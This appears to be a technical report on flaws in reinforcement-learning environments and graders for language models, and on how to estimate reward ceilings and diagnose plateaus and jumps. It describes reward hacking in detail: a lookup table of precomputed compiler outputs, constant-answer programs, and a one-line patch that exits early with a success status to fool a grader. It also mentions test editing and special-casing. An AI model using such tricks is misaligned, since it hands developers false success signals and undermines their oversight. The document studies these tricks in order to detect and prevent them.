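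In another environment, the task was to write a C compiler. One agent used an existing compiler in the sandbox to generate the correct outputs in advance and stored them in a table. The grader was supposed to catch this by testing altered copies of the test programs, but the alterations only changed names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best genuine compiler. When the engineers altered more of the code, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs.

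### High scores for a constant answer

Some environments gave a high score to a program that did the same thing in every test. One task was to write a graphics driver, the software that turns drawing commands into an image. Part of a driver compiles shaders, small programs that control how objects look. In 93% of the visible shader-compilation tests, the shader was supposed to fail to compile, so a driver that rejected every shader would pass those tests.

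The three best sessions scored between 0.71 and 0.76. Rejecting every shader accounted for about 80% of each score, or roughly 0.57 to 0.61. The best driver that didn't reject every shader scored only 0.37 in total, presumably because an unfinished compiler accepts many shaders it should reject.

The WebAssembly environment had a similar flaw. The task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers can run. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly 28.74.

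A constant answer can hold back training even when honest work can score higher. General Reasoning compared sessions in groups of 16. In a hypothetical group with 12 constant-answer programs and four honest interpreters that score 10, 20, 25 and 38.3, the mean is about 27.4. All 12 constant-answer sessions are above the mean and three of the four honest ones are below it, so the update discourages most of the honest work.

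If the policy gave the constant answer in every session, the curve would level off at 28.74 and the reward-driven updates would stop. An engineer might conclude that the policy had learned to build three quarters of an interpreter, even though it hadn't built any of it.

One of General Reasoning's fixes was to score such programs with Youden's J. For a shader compiler, this is the share of valid shaders it accepts plus the share of invalid shaders it rejects, minus one. A program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 on average.

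A cryptography environment multiplied the two shares instead. A constant answer then scores 0, but a coin toss scores 0.25. In a simulation, a program that guessed at random scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partly finished reference program.

### Why a false zero biases learning

*Avalon-M1* notes that a trainer can retry or drop a lost session but will treat a zero reward that the environment returns by mistake as a real failure.

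Consider again a sandbox that tends to run out of memory when the policy runs the full test suite. Suppose careful attempts run the suite and quick attempts don't:

| | Careful attempts | Quick attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches, without crashes | 60% | 50% |
| Crash rate | 30% | 2% |
| Mean reward if crashes score 0 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Mean reward if the trainer drops crashes | 0.60 | 0.50 |

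If crashes count as zeros, training favors quick attempts because they crash less often, even though careful attempts produce more correct patches. If both kinds crashed 16% of the time, the mean reward would be about 0.50 for careful attempts and 0.42 for quick ones, and training would favor careful work. Dropping the crashed attempts removes the bias only if they would have succeeded as often as other attempts of the same kind.

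Infrastructure failures can also cluster by type of task. *iCoder-27B* warns that if a compiler or simulator keeps failing and every failure scores zero, the results look like a lasting gap in the model's abilities. The model's training system retries only the failures on a fixed list and counts all others as the policy's own.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, makes a similar distinction. The system gives no weight to attempts that fail because of the infrastructure but keeps valid attempts that the policy left unfinished. It also sets a separate time limit for each stage, because sandbox setup and testing sometimes take much longer than usual. Under a single limit, a slow setup would leave the policy less time to work.

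A policy can also learn the wrong behavior from an environment that doesn't crash. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini, gives examples in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a guest post for Latent Space. In one, a simulated customer database returns old records when it is busy. A sales agent makes sensible decisions from those records, receives low rewards, and learns to send generic emails instead of moving sales forward. In another, a customer-support environment rewards the agent for marking a ticket as resolved, whether or not it has solved the customer's problem.

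These examples illustrate failures that Auriel W has seen repeatedly, but the post gives no measurements. Its rule of thumb is to fix the environment first if it causes more than 5% of episodes to fail. About 16% of early KAT-Coder rollouts had a sandbox failure, which would be well over that limit. A rate below 5% can still be a problem if the failures mostly affect one useful behavior.

### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

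A reward can mislead even when the software calculates it exactly as intended. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information.

The reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The first measured how closely the answer matched the reference. The second rewarded answers whose words appeared in the retrieved text. The other three penalized excessive searches, repeated searches and invalid tool calls. Because the parts were independent, a model that gave a wrong answer could still increase its reward by avoiding these penalties.

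At about step 500, the model answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right on average. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Verma then replaced the sum with a formula that gives the last four parts no weight when the answer is completely wrong and gradually more weight as the answer improves.

According to the log's text, the reward was still climbing at about step 1,302 while accuracy fell, but the accompanying table shows a collapse in the training score at that step. Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it. The collapse returned at step 1,416, so Verma blamed the structure of the reward. But a later run with an ungated sum got worse without collapsing, so the structure alone probably doesn't explain the collapse.

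The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. Two evaluations of a later checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not been able to explain the difference. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall between steps 500 and 1,000, so the fall is convincing only if the same evaluation produced the accuracy figures for both steps.

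### Plateaus with other causes

An earlier version of the same search agent got a reward only for correct answers. Its performance levelled off, partly because of a limit on the number of turns. The grader was scoring answers correctly, but some questions required two or three searches, and the agent ran out of turns before it could answer them. When Verma raised the limit to four turns, accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 points.

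Verma also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. The first run collapsed within 30 steps, with the model writing only about four tokens at a time. Five rounds of changes produced a stable run, but its mean reward barely changed, from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

Most of that reward had little to do with fixing bugs. Verma had added partial rewards for activity, such as running commands and changing the code, to give the model something to learn from. The highest reward was about 0.37, so the 5% of rollouts that passed a test contributed at most about 0.02 to the mean. The other rollouts therefore supplied roughly nine tenths of the reward on the curve.

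Verma attributes the plateau mainly to rare successes, partial rewards that encouraged activity instead of repairs, and a model too weak for the tasks. These explanations fit the numbers, but this run can't show how much each one contributed.

Broken tests may have contributed, since the audits found many in SWE-bench, but they are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Before further training, Du and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model solved 57–64% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the cleaner subset, so even a model that isn't especially large can solve many tasks of this kind.

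### What environment builders report

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking, the exploitation of grader errors, as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said checking for reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. Resistance remained a priority even though, according to Barber and Denain, models had become less likely to exploit such errors over the previous year.

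Interviewees also described poor imitations of real software. Many environments for office tasks use copies of websites such as Slack, because training on the live sites would be impractical. A researcher at an AI lab complained that developers often generate these copies with AI and leave them full of bugs. A policy trained on such a copy could lose reward because a button doesn't work, or learn a procedure that fails on the real site.

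The interviews show what builders worry about, but not how common the problems are. Some interviewees sell environments, which gives them a reason to stress the harm done by poor quality. Still, researchers who buy or use environments raised the same concerns, and General Reasoning's experience with public environments supports those concerns.

### Missing comparisons and selective disclosure

During the *Avalon-M1* run, the model's average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. General Reasoning had no matching run with the unrepaired environments, so it is impossible to tell how much the repairs contributed. The model improved with some errors still unrepaired, and it might have improved nearly as much with fewer repairs.

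The run's reward curve doesn't settle the question either, because the mix of environments kept changing. The trainer sampled an environment more often when its average reward was rising or falling quickly. A new exploit that made the reward jump would therefore increase that environment's share of the mix, and a repair that lowered the reward could do the same.

These reports also depend on what people look for and choose to publish. General Reasoning runs the platform that served its environments and plans to release repaired versions of popular public ones, so it has an interest in showing that the originals were faulty, but it also published many faults in its own software. Sakana acknowledged its evaluation flaw only after outsiders had tested the kernels. Outsiders can't count errors that a company repairs privately or never notices.

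Helff and colleagues made a controlled comparison by training two copies of a model on logic puzzles and changing only the checker. Doing the same for a model like Avalon-M1 would require two full training runs, one of them in environments the engineers already knew were faulty.

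## Estimating the highest reward a task set allows

A reward curve that levels off at 0.70 may be close to the best its task set allows or far below it. To find out which, engineers need an estimate of the limit, and they could mean any of three limits:

- The *achievable ceiling* is the limit for honest work. It depends on the tasks and the grader.
- The *maximum obtainable reward* is the highest mean reward that any behaviour can earn, exploits included. It can't be lower than the achievable ceiling.
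- The *asymptote* is the level at which one model, trained with one recipe, flattens out or at which a fitted curve predicts that it will.

### The ceiling as a weighted sum

To calculate the ceiling, engineers sort the tasks into types and add up what each type pays:

ceiling = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Each w is the share of attempts that go to one type of task, and each c is the mean reward that correct work earns on it. Here is the sum for a set of 1,000 tasks that the trainer samples equally often:

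| Type of task | Tasks | Reward for correct work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts anything | 60 | 1 | 0.060 |
| Sound, but rejects 5% of correct work | 820 | 0.95 | 0.779 |
| All | 1,000 | – | 0.839 |

If the mean reward rises clearly above 0.839, the policy may be exploiting the grader or reproducing solutions from earlier training, or the estimate may be wrong. For example, the estimate could be too low because it treats the 5% rejection rate as random when the rejections actually depend on format. The policy can then learn to avoid them, which raises the limit to 0.88 without cheating. If the policy can also overwrite the tests, the maximum reward is 1.

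A single batch mean above the 0.839 ceiling is weak evidence of exploitation, because with 64 tasks in a batch, random variation gives a perfect policy's batch mean a standard deviation of about 0.04. A mean below the ceiling doesn't rule out exploitation either, since a weak policy can cheat on some tasks and still score below it.

The weights change if the trainer changes the mix of tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common filter that permanently removes any task once its pass rate reaches 0.9. In the example, if the policy mastered every solvable task, the filter would leave only the 120 unsolvable ones in the training mix, and the training reward would fall to zero. Engineers should therefore compare the ceiling with the reward on a fixed validation set.

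Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, did the same kind of calculation for a dataset of Tamil phone calls, where a model must judge whether a speaker has finished talking. An audio language model supplied the labels. They were 99.3% accurate on the 62.3% of test clips where an earlier rule-based label agreed, and 93.5% accurate on the rest, which gives a ceiling of 97.1%. A model that scored well above this would have to be reproducing the labeller's mistakes. The best model scored 86.13%, so label errors weren't what limited its score. The ceiling is approximate because it is based on 197 clips and one listener.

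### Running the gold solutions

The easiest way to estimate c is to run each task's gold solution through the grader several times, on the same machines and with the same network rules as in training. If the gold solution never passes, something is wrong with the task, the solution or the environment. If it passes nine times in ten, the test is flaky, and 0.9 is a reasonable estimate of c for that task.

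Ten runs are too few to find every flaky test. A test that fails 5% of the time has a 0.60 probability of passing all ten. The average over a large set is still a good estimate, because flaky tests that happen to pass every run are balanced by others that fail more often than usual.

The method's main weakness is that it tests only one solution, usually the one the tests were designed for. On the pylint task, for example, the gold solution gives a c of 1, although most correct patches receive no reward. The method therefore tends to overestimate the ceiling.

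METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) applies a gold baseline to a different grader, project maintainers. All the gold patches pass the automated tests, but the maintainers merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divides a model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. The 68% isn't a strict upper limit, because a model could write a patch that maintainers like better than the gold patch.

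### Auditing the tasks that no attempt has passed

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 tasks have never been passed. If all recorded passes are genuine, every unsolvable task must be among these 300, so unsolvable tasks lower the ceiling by at most 30 points.

To narrow this down, reviewers examine a random sample of 100 of the 300 tasks and judge 40 to be broken. This suggests about 120 broken tasks, or a loss of 12 points. The 95% interval for the broken share is about 31% to 50%, so the loss is roughly 9 to 15 points. In the earlier example, this range would put the ceiling between 0.81 and 0.86, so a reward of 0.85 wouldn't yet be a reason for alarm.

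The sample must be random. If reviewers pick the tasks that look most suspicious, they can't apply the resulting share to the rest.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and teams can correct for these the same way they correct for a grader's. If reviewers find every broken task but also mark 20% of sound ones as broken, the true share of broken tasks is (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 25%. The estimate falls from 120 broken tasks to 75. Teams can measure the false-alarm rate by adding tasks they know to be sound to the set under review.

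This kind of audit tends to understate the loss because it misses tasks that a few attempts have passed by luck, memory or cheating, even if almost all correct work on them fails. Auditing a second random sample, from the other 700 tasks, would show how common such cases are.

### What repeated failure shows

If a policy passes a task with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest pass rate consistent with n failures at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n when n is large.

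The upper limit on a task's true pass rate is 31% after a single group of eight failures, 4.6% after 64 failures, and 2.3% after 128. One all-zero group therefore provides very little information about a task. Even with 64 attempts per task, some solvable tasks in a large set will look unsolvable. Among 300 tasks with a true pass rate of 4.6%, about 15 would show no passes.

The limit applies to one policy at one stage of training. It can't show that a task is unsolvable, however many attempts fail, because a stronger policy might pass. For example, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess puzzles that have one best move at each step. The models rarely solved the hardest of five difficulty levels, so the researchers left that level out of their average scores. It would have been a mistake to discard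 those puzzles as broken, because each has a known solution.

### Passes by other models and by people

If any model has passed a task, the grader can give reward on that task. The share of tasks that at least one model has passed is therefore a lower bound on the reward obtainable with the best behaviour on each task. It is a lower bound on the ceiling for correct work only if the passing solutions were correct and pass reliably.

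This estimate can be too low when the models are weak. In 2025, when Brand and Denain reviewed SWE-bench Verified, the top five submissions had together solved 415 of the 500 tasks, or 83%. Individual models have since scored well above 83%.

The estimate can also be too high when it draws on many attempts. Suppose an unsolvable task accepts 2% of wrong attempts. If five models make 64 attempts each, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one wrong attempt will pass and make the task look solvable. Similarly, if correct work passes only when the model guesses a hidden function name, one lucky guess makes the task count as fully solved. Engineers should therefore read the passing attempts on rarely solved tasks before counting them.

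A human baseline avoids some of these problems. If a skilled person solves a task using only the prompt and files that the policy receives, the task is almost certainly solvable as intended. A gold solution doesn't show this as reliably, because its author often had more information. A person's failure is weaker evidence that a task is unsolvable, because people run out of time or lack specialist knowledge, so a human score usually underestimates the ceiling. Human baselines are also expensive, so they are best kept for tasks on which cheaper methods disagree.

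### Fitting a curve to the run

Engineers can also extrapolate the reward curve to see where it will flatten out. Khatri and colleagues tested this approach in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the mean reward after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the starting reward, and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours the policy takes to make half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

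They fitted the curve in five steps:

1. Hold out 1,000 problems from the training set and, every 100 steps, measure the pass rate with 16 attempts at each.
2. Discard the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, when the reward rises quickly and less predictably.
3. Try every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, combined with 100 evenly spaced values of C_mid from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours.
4. For each pair, find the B that fits best.
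5. Keep the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Three runs of the same recipe gave values of A within 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

The choice of formula matters much more than that. In their longest run, the reward levelled off near 0.65, and a sigmoid fitted to the first half of the run predicted 0.645. A power law, the usual formula for ordinary pre-training, predicted 1.0. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500 lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 but didn't change the sigmoid's.

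These forecasts were accurate partly because the fits ended late. With Khatri and colleagues' values for their standard recipe (A = 0.610, C_mid = 2,542 and B = 1.92), the policy had made 90% of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, where the fits stopped. In the longest run, it had made 93% by the halfway point. The results therefore show that a sigmoid can predict the last part of the rise, but they are weaker evidence that it can forecast from a curve that is still climbing steeply.

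### Why an asymptote is not a ceiling

In these training systems, one program generates the attempts and another updates the weights. The programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by having both programs compute the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, and the fitted asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

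The problems and the answer checker hadn't changed. Rounding errors in the training system accounted for at least nine of the 48 points between 0.52 and a perfect score, but an engineer who took 0.52 for the ceiling would naturally have blamed all 48 on broken problems and rejected answers.

Other changes moved the asymptote as well:

| Setup | Fitted asymptote |
|---|---|
| Early recipe, lower precision | 0.52 |
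| Early recipe, 32-bit final layer | 0.61 |
| Final recipe | 0.610 |
| Final recipe, longer attempts (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 |
| Final recipe, batches of 2,048 attempts | 0.645 |
| Final recipe, larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 |

The effect of one change can depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from their final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model's asymptote changed by no more than the margin of error, but the larger model still did better with the fix.

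If the answers that passed were correct, the highest asymptote suggests that the ceiling is at least about 0.71. The fits can't show how the remaining 0.29 divides among hard problems, wrong answer keys and correct answers that the graders rejected. Such rejections may matter, since the graders included Math-Verify, whose default setting rejected a fifth of the correct rewrites in Xin's tests.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) separates design choices that change the limit on reward from those that only change how fast training approaches it. Data and grader quality are among the choices that can change the limit, while precision and the loss function mainly affect speed. This agrees with Khatri and colleagues' results for the final recipe on the smaller model, but not with their early experiments, in which both precision and the loss function changed the limit considerably.

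### What later studies found about fitted limits

Shen and colleagues point out that a sigmoid flattens only after very long training, so shorter runs can't reliably reveal its limit. Most of their chess runs covered only the rising part, so they instead fitted a straight line in which each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to the reward. Models with more pre-training scored higher on the same puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, which is another way a curve's level reflects the model as well as the tasks.

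Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared both formulas. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model once on mathematics and once on mathematics plus coding, fitted both curves to the benchmark scores from the first 200 steps, and then continued training to step 350. Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost identical, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the sigmoid had predicted, so the close fit to the first 200 steps did not show whether scores would level off.

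Stable parameters do not guarantee accuracy either. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) used the same sigmoid to model the cumulative share of training theorems that its system had solved. The fitted asymptote varied by only 1.1% when part of the data was removed. The paper still treats the fits as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe the true limit.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) studies a different kind of curve, but its rule for fitted limits would also suit reward curves. The paper accepts a fitted limit only if the last fifth of the curve is almost flat. If the curve is still rising, it would report the value only as a lower bound. On five of its six benchmarks, the fitted limit was the highest score already observed.

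### SWE-bench Verified

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has been studied closely enough that several of these methods can be compared on it. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks. If no model could pass any of the 82 and the other 418 were sound, the ceiling would be 418/500, or 83.6%. The table lists this estimate alongside estimates from other sources.

| Basis of the estimate | Implied ceiling |
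|---|---|
| Tasks that run reliably on Epoch AI's systems | 96.8% |
| Brand and Denain's review | 90–95% |
| The original SWE-bench team's view | 87–95% |
| OpenAI's audit, if no flawed task can pass | 83.6% |
| Tasks solved by at least one of five leading submissions in 2025 | 83.0% |

When OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was reasonable at the time to think models were approaching a ceiling near 84%.

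They then exceeded it. A commenter in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had been estimating models' abilities from their scores on this benchmark but hadn't published the estimates, because without a known saturation point the estimates "could really be anything". The commenter hadn't been sure that Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% was possible.

The scores below come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents. The third column gives the minimum number of OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks that each model passed, assuming its score covers all 500 tasks and it passed all of the other 418.

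| Model | Score | Flawed tasks passed, at least | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 52 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 60 | 73% |

These figures are minimums because they assume Mythos 5 passed all the other tasks. If it passed 97% of them, it must have passed about 72 of the 82. Its score is also slightly above the ranges estimated by Brand and Denain and by the SWE-bench team, so their estimates, like OpenAI's audit, now look too low as limits on scores.

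Memorized fixes could account for many of these passes, but Anthropic disputes that they explain the improvement. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the company used a Claude-based auditor to look for memorized solutions. Another page of the summary, *Section 6*, reports that pass rates stayed stable as the memorization filter changed. This is evidence against widespread copying from memory, but it would be harder to detect a model that recalled one function name and wrote the rest of the patch itself.

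The estimate may also be too low, because OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and those that are merely extremely difficult have a c above 0.

The scores show that the maximum obtainable reward is at least 95.5%, but the achievable ceiling could be anywhere from the mid-80s to the high 90s. A policy trained on a private set with the same flaws couldn't have seen the official fixes, so its limit in practice might be closer to 84%.

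### How models scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, yet the best score at the time was 80.3%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* attributes that score to Fable 5, while R&D World attributes it to Mythos 5 and lists Fable 5 at 80.0%. The two models share a base model, so the difference hardly matters here.

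A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes tasks with weak tests, which correct work passes, so the score seems impossible only if one assumes that every broken task gives zero reward. The table shows the arithmetic for both of OpenAI's reviews.

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score if no broken task can pass | 72.6% | 65.9% |
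| Broken tasks with tests that check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Highest score if those tasks can pass | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Other broken tasks passed at 80.3%, at least | 26 of 170 | 36 of 180 |

Weak tests therefore explain only part of the gap. The model must also have passed at least 15–20% of the tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts. If it passed 95% of the sound tasks instead of all of them, that share rises to about a third. The split is approximate because the engineers often found more than one flaw in a task.

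Memorization probably matters less here than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's search for contamination found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete official fix word for word. A model can still pass some of these tasks by happening to choose the detail that a strict test requires, especially if it follows the style of the existing code.

A model can also pass a task by looking up the answer. When Dan and colleagues blocked one leading model's access to GitHub, it lost 114 passes, or 15.6% of the benchmark. That is several times the 26 to 36 passes still unexplained, but it isn't known whether the model that scored 80.3% could reach the official fixes in the same way.

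The vendor Morph lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. If that score is for the same 731 tasks, the model passed at least 126 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents and researcher judged broken, and at least 175 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Morph also reports that the best score on Scale AI's standardized leaderboard for the public tasks is 61.5%, by a different model. It attributes the spread in reported scores to different data splits and different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. The 61.5% score alone would not conflict with a ceiling of 70%.

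## Finding the cause of a plateau or a jump

Comparing a reward curve with an estimated ceiling can show that the curve's level needs explaining, but it doesn't identify the cause. To find the cause, engineers look for observations that would differ between the possible causes.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Unsolvable tasks | The same tasks stay at zero, and their gold solutions also fail |
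| Plateau | Correct work rejected | A second grader accepts many of the rejected attempts |
| Plateau | Tasks too hard for the model | Tasks stay at zero, but gold solutions and a stronger model's correct attempts pass |
| Plateau | Loss of output diversity | Attempts at a task look alike, and some tasks that an older checkpoint could solve drop to zero |
| Plateau | Length or turn limit | Failed attempts cluster at the limit, and the same checkpoint scores higher with a larger limit |
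| Plateau | Optimiser fault | Rewards are correct and vary within groups, but pass rates don't rise even on a few easy tasks |
| Plateau | Constant answer or fully learned exploit | Many attempts get exactly the same score, and a second grader scores them lower |
| Jump | Exploit | A second grader's score doesn't rise, and the best-paid attempts share a trick |
| Jump | Learned output format | A grader that ignores format gives similar scores before and after |
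| Jump | Real new skill | An independent grader also shows the rise, including on held-out tasks |
| Jump | Change of data mix | Curves for individual tasks don't jump |
| Jump | Altered grader | The current grader also gives high rewards to attempts from before the jump |

Verma also starts from the symptom. If the reward is stuck at zero, Verma first checks whether rewards vary within groups, whether the software extracts answers correctly, and how the trainer rewards format. If the reward rises while evaluation scores fall, Verma examines each part of the reward separately and looks at what the model is doing.

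### Splitting the mean into tasks

A change in the mix of tasks can move the mean reward without any learning. Suppose easy tasks have an average reward of 0.80 and hard ones 0.30. If the trainer raises the share of easy tasks from 24% to 50%, the mean rises from 0.42 to 0.55 even if the policy stays the same. Plotting a separate curve for each task in a fixed set removes this effect.

A flat mean can also hide learning. *RLoop* (2025) counts the validation problems that a later checkpoint can solve and an earlier one can't. The policy kept learning to solve new problems throughout training, but its overall performance stagnated because it forgot others at a similar rate. Unsolvable tasks would instead stay at zero throughout.

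Loss of diversity can cause forgetting of this kind. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks pass@256, the share of problems that a policy solves at least once in 256 attempts. Training enabled the policy to solve some new problems, but pass@256 could still fall because the policy stopped solving others. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case, in which the policy's most common answer served as the answer key. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% newly learned, while average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Accuracy can hold up despite such losses if a policy becomes more reliable on the problems it can still solve.

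Checking the share of groups with identical rewards narrows the search further. If every reward is zero in most groups, the tasks may be unsolvable or too hard. If rewards still vary within groups, random grader errors or an optimiser fault become more likely.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard prompts often stay unsolved for many training steps before the model abruptly starts solving them. Until then, the rewards don't show which prompts the model is close to solving.

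A few passes don't prove that a task is solvable. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes an infeasible task that requires an invalid tool. A policy might still pass at least once in 16 attempts by directly reading the database behind the service. A filter that keeps every task with a pass would put this exploitable task into the training set.

### Length limits and optimiser faults

To test whether a length limit is lowering the score, engineers can rerun a saved checkpoint with twice the limit, without further training. If the score rises, the limit was lowering it. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the limit had no effect, because a policy trained under a short limit may have learned to stop early.

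According to Gupta and Joshi, penalizing cut-off attempts adds noise to the reward, while leaving them out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

Training on a few dozen sound tasks that the policy passes about half the time can reveal an optimiser fault. Learning should be fastest on these tasks, so if their pass rates don't rise, the training code or settings are probably at fault. A rise doesn't rule out subtler problems. The rounding mismatch in Khatri and colleagues' runs, for example, still allowed learning but lowered the level at which it stopped.

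### Grading the same attempts again

Running a second grader on stored attempts keeps the policy fixed, so any difference in scores comes from the graders. Someone still has to read a sample of the disagreements, because the second grader can also be wrong.

Held-out tasks can't replace a second grader. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that new inputs can reveal memorized cases, but if the same judge grades them, they can fail to reveal a shortcut that works on that judge everywhere. In one example, a system revised a model's prompt instead of its weights. One revision copied vocabulary the judge favoured, and the pass rate for the model's explanations jumped from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

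Regrading old attempts can reveal a change in the grader. If attempts from before a jump also get high rewards when regraded, the grader changed and the policy may not have. This check matters in runs like *Avalon-M1*, where engineers repaired environments throughout training.

Another harmless cause of a jump is that the policy has learned the answer format. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to put their answers in a box because Math-Verify would otherwise reject them. Scoring the answers with a grader that ignores format can identify this cause, because that score would change little while the original grader's score rises.

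### A jump from 0.42 to 0.55

In a hypothetical training run on bug-fixing tasks, engineers measure the mean reward on a fixed validation set of 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each. The mean reward stays near 0.42 until step 400 and reaches 0.55 by step 420. Because the set is fixed, a change in the mix of validation tasks can't explain the jump.

The curves for individual tasks show that 130 tasks, or 13%, went from no passes to eight out of eight. The other 870 hardly changed, so these 130 account for the whole increase of 0.13.

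This pattern doesn't prove that the policy found an exploit, since large gaps in task difficulty can also cause abrupt rises, as *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* shows. But a real new skill would probably help with some tasks more than others, so it would be surprising if one took 130 tasks from zero to a perfect score within 20 steps.

The engineers first regrade the attempts from step 400 with the current grader, and every attempt at the 130 tasks still fails. This rules out a change in the grader as the cause.

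Next, they run the gold solutions, which also fail on all 130 tasks. The tasks all come from one supplier, whose containers lack a library that the tests need. The missing library explains why the tasks used to score zero, but not why they now pass.

The engineers install the library and write a second grader that checks the result of each test. They use this grader to score the gold solutions and the policy's old and new attempts.

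| Attempts at the 130 tasks | Pass rate, original grader | Pass rate, second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Gold solutions | 0% | 98% |
| Policy at step 400 | 0% | 31% |
| Policy at step 420 | 100% | 0% |

The policy's new attempts all fail, so neither a new skill nor a better format caused the jump. The policy was fixing some of these bugs at step 400, but the missing library kept it from earning any reward.

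Finally, the engineers read the passing patches. Each one adds a line that ends the program with a success status as soon as the tests load it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists this among the known ways to cheat on coding tests, along with editing tests and writing special cases for their inputs. The supplier's grader checks only the exit status, so it counts the early exit as a pass. The graders for the other 870 tasks check for the result of each test, so an early exit earns no reward there.

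To confirm the cause, the engineers submit a patch containing only that line, and it passes all 130 tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a similar check for simulator bugs, using a scripted policy to try to reproduce the suspicious behaviour.

Comparing rewards with and without the exploit also helps, because an attempted exploit doesn't always raise the reward. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), reading a planted solution file reliably helped models win, but exploiting planted logic bugs had mixed effects.

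Scores on these tasks rose together because the same early-exit line worked on every task from the supplier. Every group had previously scored all zeros, so the first attempt that exited early received an advantage of +2.65, while honest attempts still earned no reward.

If the graders for the other 870 tasks are accurate, the intended reward fell from about 0.46 to 0.42 while the measured reward rose from 0.42 to 0.55. The intended reward started higher because it includes the 31% of correct attempts that the broken containers had rejected.

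### Tasks made impossible on purpose

The 130 broken tasks happened to reveal the exploit because no patch could pass them legitimately. Engineers can deliberately build such *canary tasks*, where any pass is a false positive.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made existing coding tasks impossible by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter their tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value, so a test might require 3 where the instructions imply 2. A "conflicting" change keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it.

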